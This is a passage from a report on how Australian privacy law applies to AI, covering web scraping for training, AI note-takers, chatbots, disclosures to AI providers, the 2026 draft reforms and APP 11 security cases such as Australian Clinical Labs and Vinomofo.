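The best-known Australian scraping case involved Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from public websites, including social media, and built a search tool for police. In 2021 the Commissioner found that it had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means, and ordered it to stop and destroy what it had collected in Australia. Clearview sought review but later withdrew its application, so the determination stands. The OAIC cites a May 2023 tribunal decision in the case as an example of scraping that counts as collection.

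Clearview collected the photographs to identify people. Someone training a language model usually has no interest in any particular person, which makes the collection less intrusive, but the same tests apply. In *Court Data Australia*, which concerned court listings published online, the Tribunal held that a company may not disregard what the people concerned know and reasonably expect just because the information is publicly available.

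Under the OAIC's developer guide, a developer must begin with a current purpose, since an undefined future product does not justify collecting anything. It should then exclude sources it does not need, such as public social media profiles, and filter out personal information before training. The OAIC regards scraping as generally covert. Whether that makes it unfair depends on factors such as how sensitive the information is, how the model will be used and whether the person the information describes chose to publish it. For example, a person has not chosen to publish information about their illness if a friend posts about it.

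Developers have a serious objection to these rules. A large crawl covers billions of pages, and a developer has no contact details for most of the people mentioned on them. To notify these people, it would first have to identify them, which means collecting more personal information. It also can't ask for consent before it knows that a page contains someone's diagnosis or religion. If the law requires individual notice and consent, no one can lawfully train a model on the open web, which gives an advantage to companies that already have millions of users they can ask.

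APP 5 requires only reasonable steps to notify people, so the OAIC sensibly says that developers who cannot contact people individually can publish a general notice. The notice should list the categories of information collected and the kinds of websites it came from, with domain names and web addresses if possible, and should be published a reasonable time before training starts. Few people will see such a notice, but it would at least let journalists and website owners find out what the developer collected.

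The answer on consent is less satisfactory. The rule for sensitive information has no general exception for when consent is impracticable, and the OAIC does not accept that a website consents on its users' behalf by failing to block scrapers. It tells developers to delete sensitive information if they have neither consent nor an exception. But a crawler that downloads a page has already collected what is on it, even if a filter later removes the sensitive parts. Deletion limits the harm, but the OAIC does not say that it remedies the breach. On a strict reading, almost any large crawl breaches APP 3, and developers depend on the OAIC choosing not to enforce it strictly.

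A developer that buys or downloads someone else's dataset is still collecting the personal information in it, so the developer must look into how the supplier gathered that information and may have to delete material before training.

### AI note-takers

An AI note-taker records a conversation, transcribes it and usually writes a summary. The OAIC's examples of collection include recordings and transcripts of online business meetings, including those that AI systems generate. A company should therefore be able to explain why it needs a full recording rather than a short summary. It should also tell everyone at the start of the meeting, including guests from other firms, that it is being recorded. Secret recording is likely to be unfair and may also be unlawful, because state laws differ on whether a participant can record a conversation without the others' agreement.

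Meetings also produce sensitive information that nobody planned to collect. If a colleague explains that she missed a deadline because of chemotherapy, the transcript now contains health information. The simplest precaution is to let anyone pause the tool and to delete such passages afterwards. A feature that recognises speakers by voice needs more care because a stored voiceprint is probably a biometric template, which is itself sensitive information.

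Nearly all the information in a medical consultation is sensitive. Patients expect a doctor to take notes, and a clinic can usually infer consent to this from what they say during the consultation. It should not assume that they have also agreed to an audio recording by an outside company's software. A practice that buys an AI note-taking tool should ask each patient before using it, explain what it records and who receives the recorded information, and offer the same appointment without it. Otherwise, the consent may not be informed or voluntary. A patient who is confused or in severe pain may lack the capacity to consent.

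The information collected must also be necessary. The OAIC cites an old complaint about a doctor who photographed a patient for the medical file when treatment did not require it. A clinic that keeps the audio of a consultation after the doctor has checked the written note may also be going beyond what is necessary. If the note-taking software adds a suspected diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned, the clinic has collected that information too.

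### Customer chatbots

If the insurer adds a chatbot to its website, APP 3 applies to what customers type into it, because the OAIC treats this as solicited information. The chatbot should not ask for a date of birth before it answers a general question about flood cover. It also should not tell someone who has just had a car accident that sharing more will speed up the claim, unless the details are needed. The IRE determination suggests that such a prompt could be unfair even if it is true, particularly when the customer is distressed.

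A customer asking about flood cover might also volunteer that she has depression. The insurer could argue that it never asked for this information, so APP 4, the principle on unsolicited information, applies. It could then comply by promptly destroying or de-identifying the information. If APP 3 applies instead, the insurer may have breached it by recording health information without valid consent. The OAIC's broad example favours APP 3. To be safe, the insurer could ask customers at the start to leave out medical details, and send anyone making an injury claim to a form that requests consent.

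The opening message is also the natural place for the APP 5 notice. In one of the OAIC's examples, a developer puts a sentence above the input box to say that it uses conversations to retrain the model, with a fuller explanation in its privacy policy. (Reuse of existing customer data for training is a matter for APP 6.)

### The proposed "fair and reasonable" test

The 2026 draft Bill would replace the tests in APPs 3, 4 and 6 with a rule that an organisation must not collect, use or disclose personal information unless this is lawful, and fair and reasonable in the circumstances. The Attorney-General's Department's draft lists seven matters to consider:

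- whether a reasonable person would expect the handling
- whether it relates to the organisation's functions or activities
- whether the organisation is transparent about its means and purposes
- whether less information, or information that is not personal, would serve the purpose
- whether the individual has a genuine choice
- the impact on privacy and the risk of harm, including whether these are proportionate to the benefits
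- if the individual is a child, the child's best interests as a primary consideration

Hamilton Locke's *Avoiding the regulatory whack-a-mole* explains that an organisation need not satisfy every factor, because strength on one can offset weakness on another. Necessity would therefore no longer be a separate requirement, and the arguments in the IRE case about that word would matter much less. Consent would not excuse unfair handling, and the rule about collecting directly from the individual would disappear.

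Sensitive information would still require consent, which would have to be unambiguous as well as voluntary, informed, current and specific. But the draft adds an exception for information from publicly available documents, including those behind a registration page or paywall that an ordinary member of the public can get past. This would remove the developers' biggest legal obstacle to scraping, though they would still have to show that the scraping was fair and reasonable. Another new exception would cover information strictly necessary to provide a service the customer has requested, which would help the insurer's chatbot with injury claims.

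The draft also confirms that generating or deriving information can count as collecting it. It shortens the APP 5 notice so that it covers only the fact and circumstances of the collection and the purposes for which the organisation intends to use or disclose the information.

The main objection to the new test is its uncertainty. An organisation would have to weigh seven factors with no fixed weights, and the OAIC would enforce the test only after the fact. *Bunnings* shows how uncertain such weighing can be, because the Commissioner and the Tribunal considered suitability, alternatives and proportionality on the same facts and reached opposite conclusions. The Tribunal's ruling also came more than four years after Bunnings had switched the system off. Supporters can reply that "fair means" and "reasonably necessary" are already vague, and that a published list at least gives companies factors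 to consider. The OAIC would also issue guidance.

That reply works better for ordinary uses, such as the insurer's summaries, than for scraping. A developer could defend scraping by pointing to a relevant business function, careful filtering and the benefits of the model. But the people whose information it took would have had no real choice, and most would not know about the collection. The draft does not indicate which argument should prevail, so developers might have to wait for a tribunal to decide.

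## Giving personal information to AI providers in Australia and overseas

Even when an insurer has lawfully collected a medical report for a claim, APP 6 restricts the purposes for which it may use or disclose the report, and APP 8 adds conditions if it discloses the report to someone overseas. Most hosted AI products raise both issues because using them sends the prompt to another company's computer.

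### Use and disclosure

The Act does not define "use" or "disclosure". According to the OAIC's *Chapter 8 APP 8 cross-border disclosure of personal information*, an organisation uses personal information when it handles it within its effective control. It discloses the information when it makes it accessible to others outside the organisation and gives up effective control over its later handling. A disclosure can occur whatever the recipient's intentions, and even if the recipient already knew the information. Accidental releases count as disclosures, as do unauthorised releases by employees in the course of their duties. Theft by a hacker does not, although it may reveal a breach of APP 11.

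Giving information to a contractor is usually a disclosure. The OAIC accepts limited exceptions and gives the example of an overseas cloud provider that only stores the information and lets the customer access it. Giving information to that provider may be a use rather than a disclosure if a binding contract limits the provider to those tasks, requires subcontractors to accept the same limits, and leaves the customer in effective control. Factors that indicate control include whether the customer can retrieve, change and permanently delete the information, and who else can see it.

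A language model does more than store a prompt, since it has to process the whole text to produce a summary. The OAIC nevertheless treats entering customer data into a proprietary AI system as a use if protections ensure that the data will not reach anyone outside the organisation, including the system's developer. This suggests that automated processing on a provider's machines need not be a disclosure in itself. The terms and settings of the service then decide most cases:

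| Term or setting | Points towards use | Points towards disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on inputs | The contract forbids it | The provider may train its models on prompts or outputs |
| Retention | The provider deletes the prompt after responding, or the customer controls deletion | The provider keeps copies for its own purposes |
| Human review | The provider's staff cannot open prompts | The provider's staff can read prompts, for example to look for misuse |
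| Search and plug-ins | The customer has switched them off | The system sends parts of the prompt to a search engine or another outside service |

Training on inputs is the clearest case of disclosure, because the provider gains the information for its own purposes, and the OAIC warns that it could later appear in a response to another user. Retention alone is weaker evidence, since a stored copy that only the customer can open looks much like ordinary cloud storage. Human review is harder to classify, but if the provider reserves the right to read any prompt that its software flags, the prompts are accessible to it even if its staff rarely read them.

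Search plug-ins are easy to overlook. An insurer might negotiate excellent terms with the model's provider, but if an administrator later turns on web search, the system could send a claimant's name and injury to a company with which the insurer has no contract.

The OAIC's *Sending personal information overseas* (2019) cautions that the practical effect of the distinction between use and disclosure "should not be overstated". If the insurer keeps control, it still holds the information and remains responsible for its security, for access and correction, and for any unauthorised use. The distinction does affect liability, though. Suppose an overseas provider outside the Act carelessly exposes a batch of prompts through a flaw that no sensible check would have found. If the insurer was only using the information, it can argue that it took reasonable steps and so complied with APP 11, but if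 it disclosed the information, section 16C can make it liable anyway.

### Primary and secondary purposes

Under APP 6, an organisation may use or disclose personal information for the purpose for which it collected the information, known as the primary purpose. Any other purpose is secondary and needs an exception. The two most common exceptions are consent and reasonable expectation. The second applies if the person would reasonably expect the use or disclosure and the secondary purpose is related to the primary one. For sensitive information, such as the medical reports in a claims file, the secondary purpose must be directly related to the primary one.

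The OAIC reads ambiguous purposes narrowly. An insurer that collected a medical report to assess a claim cannot say years later that the purpose was "running an insurance business". However, the OAIC distinguishes between using AI as a tool for an existing purpose, such as customer service, and purposes that are directly about AI, such as training a model. A company that starts using a language model for work it already did is not necessarily using personal information for a secondary purpose.

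The test of expectation is objective and depends on what a properly informed, reasonable person would expect, mainly at the time of collection. A specific statement in the original collection notice and privacy policy helps to establish that expectation. A later notice may also be relevant, because expectations can change, but it carries less weight. The OAIC thinks public concern about AI will often make it difficult for organisations to show that people expected their information to be used to train a model.

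The OAIC advises organisations that are in doubt to seek consent, offer a meaningful opt-out, or both. Consent is an exception under APP 6, but an opt-out helps only as evidence of what people would reasonably expect. An insurer that emailed its customers an opt-out link and received no replies would still have to show that the new purpose was directly related to the old one.

### Pasting a claim into a public chatbot

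The OAIC's deployer guide gives an example very close to the working case, in which insurance company employees enter a customer's claim, including health information, into a publicly available chatbot and ask for a report on whether to accept the claim. The OAIC treats this as a disclosure to the chatbot's owners.

The insurer's best argument is that it disclosed the information to assess the claim, which is why it collected it. That argument is weaker if the chatbot's terms let the owner keep the prompt or train on it, because the disclosure then also serves the owner's purposes. The insurer would then have to argue that the customer would reasonably expect the disclosure, which the OAIC says may be difficult to establish if the company never specifically told customers about such disclosures. If the owner is overseas, the insurer must also comply with APP 8, and insurers rarely negotiate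 terms with the owner of a free product.

The OAIC advises against entering personal information, especially sensitive information, into public generative AI tools, partly because a company may then be unable to track or remove it. The guide also describes a training company that asked a chatbot for fictional scenarios for a course at an Australian prison. One scenario was a real case involving a former prison employee, with full names and details from ongoing court proceedings. The OAIC attributes this to the chatbot's training data, so the example does not prove that prompts leak, but it shows how a chatbot could disclose personal information from a prompt that ends up in its training data.

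The OAIC's advice is broader than the law. A handler who asks a public chatbot to explain a medical term discloses no personal information, and a claimant could validly consent to a disclosure that the OAIC would discourage. The advice is still a sensible default for a workplace, because staff cannot be expected to analyse APP 6 before every prompt. The OAIC expects robust training and auditing to support any ban.

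### Using a closed enterprise service

The insurer's planned system is easier to justify. The summary goes to the handler assessing the claim, so the model serves the purpose for which the insurer collected the file. APP 6 probably allows this without fresh consent.

That conclusion does not depend on whether the prompt is a use or a disclosure, because APP 6 applies the same purpose test to both. If the provider's staff can read prompts to fix faults, the insurer has probably disclosed the file, but still for the purpose of handling the claim. The disclosure matters mainly for APP 8 and for what the insurer tells its customers. If the provider had the right to train on prompts, the answer under APP 6 would also change, because improving the provider's product is not part of assessing the claim.

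Even when the purpose is permitted, the OAIC expects organisations to consider how to minimise the personal information in a prompt without making the output less accurate. The insurer's retrieval software could leave out bank details and replace the claimant's name with a reference number, and the handler would still get a usable summary.

The insurer must reconsider APP 6 if it uses the system for new tasks. Searching old medical reports for customers who might buy more life cover is a different purpose, even though the model, contract and security are the same.

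### Fine-tuning on old claims

Suppose the insurer now wants to fine-tune a model on 20,000 closed claims so that its summaries follow the company's format. It trains the model on its own servers and no outsider sees the data, so this is a use rather than a disclosure. The use is for a secondary purpose, because customers gave the information to make a claim, not to help the insurer build software. The OAIC takes the same view in its example of a company that fine-tunes an AI system on existing customer data. Unless that company collected the data for this purpose, it needs consent or must satisfy the reasonable expectations exception.

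The insurer could argue that training a model to summarise claims is directly related to handling claims. This is plausible for future claimants, but the people in the training data gain nothing because their claims are closed. Their expectations are a bigger obstacle. Someone who sent in a psychiatrist's report in 2017 would hardly have expected a company to train a language model on it, and a notice published in 2026 can do little to change that. Consent would solve the problem in principle, but the insurer would have to contact thousands of former customers and exclude everyone who did not agree.

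The insurer has better options. It could write a few hundred fictional claims in the right format, or put a template in the prompt instead of training. It could also de-identify the old claims, though that too needs a basis under APP 6. For new customers, the insurer could describe the training in its collection notice and ask for specific consent, separate from the consent needed to process a claim.

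If the insurer instead let an outside provider train a general model on the claims, it would be disclosing health information for another company's benefit. That disclosure seems unlikely to meet the "directly related" test without consent.

### APP 8 and section 16C

Before an organisation discloses personal information to an overseas recipient, APP 8 requires it to take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient does not breach the APPs, other than APP 1. An overseas branch of the same company is not an overseas recipient, but a foreign parent or subsidiary is, because it is a separate legal entity. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australian privacy compliance* (2026), a common mistake about APP 8 is to believe that sharing within a corporate group is just an "internal transfer".

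The OAIC generally expects an enforceable contract that requires the recipient to follow the APPs and to make its subcontractors do the same. Organisations must take more rigorous steps when the information is sensitive, when mishandling could cause more harm, or when they have not dealt with the recipient before. All three conditions apply when an insurer sends medical reports to a new AI provider.

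Large AI providers often offer standard terms that a customer cannot change. If a customer cannot reasonably obtain a full contractual promise to follow the APPs, the OAIC suggests focusing on the greatest risks, for example through limits on the purposes for which the information can be used, minimum security measures and a way to monitor compliance. A customer can also examine the provider's internal policies, although the provider may be able to change them without notice. The OAIC acknowledges that some organisations will conclude that a proposed disclosure is unwise.

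Section 16C treats certain acts of the overseas recipient as the organisation's own. The organisation may be liable even if it took every reasonable step, the recipient's breach was inadvertent, or a subcontractor was at fault. The organisation's precautions are not a defence, but the OAIC considers them when deciding how to resolve a case.

Section 16C applies only if the APPs do not already bind the recipient in relation to the information, so it is less of a concern for customers of the biggest providers. A foreign company that sells AI subscriptions to Australian businesses probably has an Australian link, which would make it responsible for its own breaches. Section 16C matters more when the recipient does no business in Australia, as may be the case for a small foreign firm that labels data or reviews outputs. The duty to take reasonable steps under APP 8 applies to disclosures to both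 kinds of recipient.

The insurer is also not liable under section 16C for anything that a foreign law requires the provider to do outside Australia. The OAIC gives the example of a disclosure to the US government that the USA PATRIOT Act compels. This exception does not cover acts that the foreign law only permits. A claimant therefore has no remedy under the Privacy Act if a foreign government lawfully forces the provider to hand over a medical report, and the OAIC suggests that organisations consider warning people of this possibility.

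### The exceptions and the unused country list

APP 8 has seven exceptions, two of which apply only to government agencies. An organisation that qualifies for an exception is exempt from both the duty to take reasonable steps and liability under section 16C.

The first exception applies if the organisation reasonably believes that the recipient is subject to a law or binding scheme substantially similar to the APPs, and that the individual can enforce it. The organisation needs a sound basis for this belief, such as independent legal advice. The OAIC does not publish a list of suitable countries, so each organisation has to make its own assessment.

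The 2024 Act added a simpler route from 11 December 2024. The government can now make regulations that prescribe a country or binding scheme, and organisations can then rely on them without assessing the foreign law themselves. The government does not appear to have used this power. *Australia's 2024-25 Privacy law reboot* (Sinclair and Dickson, 2025) reported in November 2025 that it had not whitelisted any countries. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Privacy Regulations 2025* (2025) records that the government remade the regulations under the Act without significant amendments, effective from 1 April 2026. In the Federal Register of Legislation's *Privacy Regulations 2025* (2025), the part on the APPs contains only exceptions to APP 9, the principle on government identifiers. As of August 2026, the Register listed no amendments to those regulations.

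An organisation can also rely on consent, but only after expressly telling the person what protection they would lose. According to the OAIC, the statement must at least explain that the organisation will not be accountable under the Act if the recipient mishandles the information, and that the person will have no redress under the Act. Few claimants who read that statement carefully would agree. Those who did could later withdraw their consent, and the insurer would then need a way to keep their files out of the system.

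The remaining APP 8 exceptions for private organisations cover disclosures that an Australian law or court order requires or authorises, and some of the permitted general situations, such as a serious threat to someone's life. They do not cover the situation that would suit an insurer best, a disclosure reasonably necessary for a legal claim.

### Why Australian data residency is not enough

Vendors often promise "data residency", meaning that they will store a customer's data in a particular country. But APP 8 depends on who can access the information, and only indirectly on where the servers are, so it can still apply to an AI service hosted in Sydney.

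APP 8 applies to the "disclosure" of personal information, whereas its predecessor applied to a "transfer". The Parliament of Australia's *Australian Privacy Principle 8* explains that the drafters preferred "disclosure" because "transfer" implies movement across a border. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) accordingly notes that APP 8 extends to data on Australian servers that overseas entities can access. In one of the OAIC's examples, an Australian company's foreign parent has access to the customer database to provide technical and billing support. That access is a disclosure even if the database never leaves Australia.

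If an AI provider's support engineer in another country can open an insurer's prompts to investigate a fault, the insurer may have disclosed every claims file in them. A provider's promise to keep data in Australia may also cover only stored data, while the model runs in another country at busy times. The OAIC usually treats routing information through overseas servers as a use rather than a disclosure, but running a model on the information is more than routing.

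If an insurer stores encrypted files on a foreign server and nobody there can read them, it has probably not disclosed the information. The OAIC confirms that the Act does not generally prevent organisations from storing or processing personal information in an overseas cloud, although separate restrictions apply to credit reporting data and the national electronic health record system.

APP 6 applies even when personal information stays in Australia. An Australian company that runs a chatbot on Australian servers and trains on what users type is still an outside recipient, so an insurer needs a purpose that APP 6 permits to give it a medical report.

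Local hosting has some value, particularly if the vendor also confines access to staff in Australia or requires the insurer's approval for each session from abroad. It also matters when a foreign government demands data, because the protection for acts required by foreign law covers only acts outside Australia. A provider that is bound by the APPs and receives a foreign order for data in Sydney cannot rely on that protection, and might have to choose which country's law to break. The most secure arrangement is for the insurer to run a model on its own computers, since no provider then receives the prompts. The OAIC considers such local deployment likely to protect privacy better because it limits third-party access.

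### One set of duties for everyone in the supply chain

European law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to handle personal data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. The Australian Act does not currently make this distinction, so calling an AI provider a "processor" in its contract does not reduce the provider's duties under the Act.

Each company's responsibilities depend mainly on whether it is an APP entity and holds the information. As the OAIC explains, one organisation can physically possess information that another controls. Both then hold it, and each has its own responsibilities.

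This works poorly along an AI supply chain. The insurer may buy claims software from one company that sends prompts to a second company's model, which runs in a third company's data centre. If all of them are APP entities and hold the claims files, a claimant could ask any of them for access to her information. A model provider that records prompts may also be collecting health information, for which it needs consent or an exception. Because it has no contact with claimants, in practice it depends on the insurer to obtain consent broad enough to cover the provider's collection.

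The same structure can leave gaps. Suppose the claims software comes from an Australian start-up that falls under the small business exemption and sends the prompts to a foreign model provider with no Australian link. The start-up has no duties under the Act, and the insurer might argue that APP 8 never applied to it because it gave the files to a recipient in Australia. If the insurer knew where the prompts were going, it would struggle to deny that it had itself made them accessible overseas. If it never asked, it has a better case on the wording of APP 8, but APP 11 would still require it to justify not asking if it kept control of the files.

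### What the 2026 draft Bill would change

The Attorney-General's Department's draft would introduce the concepts of controller and processor into Australian law. A processor acts on a controller's behalf if it follows the controller's written instructions, for purposes specified in those instructions. The processor would still have to comply with APP 1 and APP 11. If its acts on the controller's behalf would breach any other APP, the law would treat the breach as the controller's.

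This would resolve most of the confusion about the insurer's summaries. The insurer would handle consent, notice and access, and the provider would have to keep the prompts secure. The insurer's instructions would not need to specify technical methods, so the provider could still decide how to run its model. If the provider trained on the prompts without being instructed to, it would lose the protection and be directly responsible for that use.

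The scheme would apply only if both parties are APP entities, so it would not cover exempt start-ups or foreign providers without an Australian link, the suppliers that cause the gaps today. It also excludes companies that provide services under a federal government contract, and the existing rules would continue to apply to them.

A new definition of disclosure would have a greater effect on hosted AI. An organisation would disclose personal information whenever it made the information accessible to another person or body. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper states that this would apply even if the organisation kept some control. Storing or transmitting the information would count only if someone else could access it. The insurer could therefore no longer rely on strict contract terms to show that a prompt was only a use. It would have to show that the provider could not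 access the prompt, which depends on the system's design. Many overseas arrangements that now arguably escape APP 8 would come within it, because the draft contains no exception for disclosures to processors.

Baker McKenzie's *International Data Transfer* guide notes that the government earlier endorsed standard contractual clauses for overseas disclosures. These would have helped customers who cannot negotiate with large providers, but the draft Bill does not include them.

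The draft's "fair and reasonable" test would also replace the rule on primary and secondary purposes. The insurer would no longer need to prove that fine-tuning was directly related to handling claims, and the law would not expressly require consent for an unexpected use. The original purpose would still matter, because the Attorney-General's Department considers a later purpose less likely to be fair if people would not expect it, do not know about it or have no genuine choice. It also considers handling unlikely to be proportionate if it creates a significant risk for individuals and mainly benefits the organisation. Fine-tuning on old psychiatric reports would be hard to defend on either ground, but fine-tuning on a carefully filtered set of recent property claims might pass.

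The draft would also require consent to "trade" personal information, which includes disclosing it for money or other consideration. Disclosures to a processor are exempt only if they are for acts on the controller's behalf. If the insurer accepted a cheaper subscription in return for letting the provider train on its prompts, it could be trading its claimants' information and would need their consent.

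## What the security principle requires

APP 11 applies for as long as the insurer holds the medical report, however it classifies the report's transfer to a supplier. APP 11.1 requires an APP entity to take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" to protect personal information. APP 11.2 requires it to destroy or de-identify information it no longer needs, with some exceptions. APP 11.3, which Parliament added in 2024, specifies that the steps under both include technical and organisational measures.

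An entity holds personal information if it possesses or controls a record containing that information. The OAIC (2025) includes any record the entity has the right or power to deal with, such as files that a cloud company stores for it. An entity can also hold information it never collected. When Australian Clinical Labs (ACL), a pathology company, bought the assets of a smaller competitor in December 2021, it took over servers containing the records of more than 223,000 people and had to protect those records from that day.

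### The six harms

APP 11.1 requires an entity to protect personal information from six things. The Act does not define them, and they overlap. The meanings below follow the OAIC's guidelines.

| Harm | Meaning | Example at an insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | The entity uses the information for a purpose the Act does not permit | The sales team searches old medical reports for people who might buy life cover |
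| Interference | An attack affects the information without necessarily changing it | An intruder disables access controls and leaves claims files exposed |
| Loss | The entity accidentally loses the information, physically or electronically | A server fails and the insurer has no backup |
| Unauthorised access | Someone sees or copies the information without permission | A claims handler looks up a neighbour's injury |
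| Unauthorised modification | Someone alters the information without permission, or in a way the Act does not permit | A former employee logs in and changes the date of an accident |
| Unauthorised disclosure | The entity makes the information available to outsiders and gives up control of it in a way the Act does not permit | A handler emails a psychiatrist's report to the wrong claimant |

Only some of these involve hackers. In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Singtel Optus Pty Ltd Determination* (2026), the OAIC found that the telephone company Optus had breached APP 11.1. Customers' details had appeared in the White Pages, a public directory, although those customers had asked for them to be left out. The failures ran from October 2015 to September 2019, according to Telecompaper's *Privacy watchdog finds Optus breached privacy obligations over White Pages*, and affected 51,000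 customers, according to iTnews' *Marathon OAIC investigation finds Optus breached 51,000 customers' privacy*.

### How much is reasonable

In October 2025, the Federal Court became the first court to interpret the duty to protect information from unauthorised access, modification and disclosure, in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*. Justice Halley (2025) confirmed that the test is objective. It depends on what a reasonable person in the entity's position would do, so an entity's sincere belief that its security was good is not a defence.

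The OAIC lists five circumstances that affect what is reasonable:

- the nature of the entity, including its size, resources, complexity and business model
- the amount and sensitivity of the information
- the possible harm to individuals from a breach
- the practicality of a security measure, including its time and cost
- whether the measure itself intrudes on privacy

Cost excuses an entity only if the burden would be excessive in all the circumstances. The last item prevents an entity from collecting too much in the name of security. An insurer that can identify a caller from a policy number and a date of birth should not demand a passport scan as well. Halley's list is similar but adds the entity's cybersecurity environment and any earlier threats or attacks against the entity. What is reasonable can therefore change even if the entity and its data stay the same.

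The OAIC also expects every entity to take steps in nine areas: how it governs and trains its staff, its written policies, the security of its computer systems, control over who can see what, its dealings with outside suppliers such as cloud companies, its response to data breaches, the security of its premises, the disposal of information it no longer needs, and the use of recognised standards. It recommends layers of protection, so that one failure does not expose everything. The OAIC's *Guide to Securing Personal Information* (2018) offers questions and examples for each area, and the OAIC refers to it when it investigates.

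The nine areas are a useful checklist, but a gap in one does not prove a breach. Halley drew on financial services cases about similar duties, which establish that an entity need not find the optimal steps or take every reasonable step. The court considers whether the steps the entity took were reasonable as a whole.

### The Australian Clinical Labs judgment

ACL is one of Australia's largest private hospital pathology businesses. It bought the assets of a competitor, Medlab, which offered services such as prenatal genetic testing and tests for sexually transmitted diseases. ACL planned to bring Medlab's computers into its own network by the end of June 2022, but in February, about ten weeks after the purchase, a hacking group called Quantum broke into them, installed malware and demanded a ransom. The group took 86 gigabytes of data, including health information, passport numbers and financial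 details, and by 16 June the data was on the dark web.

Halley found serious weaknesses in the Medlab systems. One server ran a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting in January 2020. The files were not encrypted, authentication was weak, and the firewalls deleted their logs after an hour. Staff could connect remotely without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The antivirus software could not stop certain malicious files or detect someone uploading data from the server. ACL had not identified the relevant weaknesses before it bought the business.

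ACL was also poorly prepared for an attack. Its response plans did not clearly assign roles, and they recommended steps for technology that Medlab did not use. The Medlab team leader who first took charge of the response had no training in handling cyberattacks and had not seen the plans before.

ACL relied on an outside security firm, StickmanCyber, to investigate. The firm spent 44.5 hours on the incident and monitored only 3 of at least 127 affected computers. It did not research how Quantum usually operated, and on the first night it dismissed the threat to publish the data as "merely a scare tactic". ACL concluded that nobody had taken any personal information. In late March the government's Australian Cyber Security Centre warned ACL that it might have to notify the OAIC, and ACL replied that it did not believe any data had left its systems.

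Justice Halley held that ACL could not reasonably rely on StickmanCyber's advice alone, because it knew how limited the firm's work had been. The judge also found that ACL had breached APP 11.1 partly because it relied too much on outside providers and could not detect and respond to incidents by itself. An entity cannot meet the duty "simply by delegating it to another entity and doing nothing more".

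The Court ordered ACL to pay A$5.8 million, the first civil penalty in the history of the Act:

- A$4.2 million for failing to protect the information
- A$800,000 for failing to assess properly, within 30 days, whether it had suffered an eligible data breach
- A$800,000 for notifying the OAIC on 10 July, 24 days after it learned that the data was online, when it could have done so in two or three

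ACL also paid A$400,000 towards the OAIC's costs.

These sums are a poor guide to future penalties. Halley treated the failure to protect each person as a separate contravention. With a maximum of A$2.22 million for each of 223,000 people, the theoretical limit was about A$495 billion, while ACL paid about A$19 a person. The whole penalty was about 3% of ACL's net profit for the year of the attack. Halley acknowledged that A$5.8 million would seem "manifestly inadequate" if judged only on the seriousness of the case. But ACL had not acted deliberately, had begun improving its security before the attack, and had cooperated and admitted the contraventions, which all arose from a single course of conduct. The OAIC and ACL had also agreed on the amount, so the Court had to decide only whether it fell within the permissible range.

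The parties also agreed on the facts. Halley still had to be satisfied that ACL had broken the law, but nobody argued in court that its security had been good enough.

### The Vinomofo determination

Nine days later, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind issued a determination against Vinomofo, an online wine seller. On 25 September 2022, a hacker had taken data from a temporary database that the company was using to migrate customer records (Information Age's *Vinomofo blasted for security failures*). The database contained about 17 gigabytes of information on some 928,760 people (Insurance Business' *Vinomofo data breach prompts OAIC action on privacy safeguards*). Sparke Helmore's *Vinomofo data breach determination* lists names, dates of birth, contact details and order histories among the stolen data. This data was far less sensitive than Medlab's test results.

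Kind accepted that Vinomofo had gone "some way" towards taking reasonable steps, but techpartner.news' *Privacy watchdog flags security failings before Vinomofo breach* reports that the company had known for at least two years that its security needed work. The OAIC's *Vinomofo did not protect personal information from security risks, Privacy Commissioner finds* describes a business culture that did not value customer privacy, and failures in policies, procedures and training.

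Vinomofo accepted the findings. According to the OAIC's register of determinations, the company must not repeat the conduct and must take specified steps. The register lists no payment. Two companies that breached the same principle in the same year faced very different consequences, partly because the OAIC took one of them to court, and only a court can impose a civil penalty.

### Did APP 11.3 change anything?

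APP 11.3 applies to information that an entity held after 11 December 2024, whenever it acquired the information. Technical measures include encryption, antivirus software and door locks. Organisational measures include staff training and written procedures. Many protections need both. For example, a keycard system restricts entry to a records room, but someone also has to decide who gets a card and cancel cards when their holders leave.

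According to Clyde & Co's *Cyber and privacy law update* (2025), organisations must now show that they have considered and implemented both kinds of measure. On that reading, a company with excellent software and no staff training would fail automatically, whereas before 2024 it could have argued that its steps were reasonable overall.

In practice that argument was already weak. The ACL and Vinomofo breaches both happened in 2022, before APP 11.3 existed, but Halley still relied on ACL's poor response plans and untrained staff, and Kind on Vinomofo's policies and culture. The OAIC's 2018 guide had already covered these kinds of failures. Clyde & Co itself accepts that the ACL case shows organisational failures could attract the same penalties without the amendment. APP 11.3 therefore mostly wrote down an existing standard. Its main effect is to make that standard harder to overlook, particularly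 for a company that leaves privacy compliance to its IT department alone.

### Optus, Medibank and Latitude

Three much larger cases are unresolved. In one, the OAIC sued two Optus companies in August 2025 over a September 2022 hack, alleging one contravention for each of 9.5 million people (Insurance Journal, 2025). It alleges that Optus failed to take adequate security measures from October 2019 (Libatique, *Optus sued over massive customer data breach allegations*). When the OAIC announced the case, Kind warned about public-facing websites that interact with internal databases of personal information.

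A maximum penalty of A$2.22 million for every victim would total more than A$21 trillion. The New Daily (2025) pointed out that this would be impossible, since Optus' parent company was worth only about A$101.5 billion. At ACL's rate of about A$19 a person, the penalty would be roughly A$180 million, although judges do not set penalties by multiplying a rate by the number of victims. Allens' *2025 regulatory enforcement trends and what they mean for the year ahead* gives June 2027 as the date for the first stage of a class action against Optus, which the Court will hear jointly with the OAIC's case and one brought by the communications regulator.

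The OAIC sued Medibank, a health insurer, in June 2024. It alleges that Medibank failed to protect the personal information of 9.7 million people between March 2021 and October 2022 (OAIC 2024). The OAIC's *Medibank civil penalty action overview infographic* bases the allegation on Medibank's size and resources, the nature and volume of its data, and the risk of serious harm. Medibank said it would defend the case, which is still before the Court. *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027* (Maguire 2026) reports that a class action over the same breach will go to trial that month, for at least four weeks.

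Latitude, a consumer lender, suffered an attack through its supply chain in March 2023. The Australian and New Zealand privacy regulators began investigating that May and had not finished when Latitude Group Holdings (2026) published its half-year accounts in August 2026. The regulators had focused on whether the company took reasonable steps to protect customers' information and to destroy or de-identify what it no longer needed. Two groups of customers had complained to the OAIC, but nobody had filed a class action.

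### What this means for handing data to a supplier

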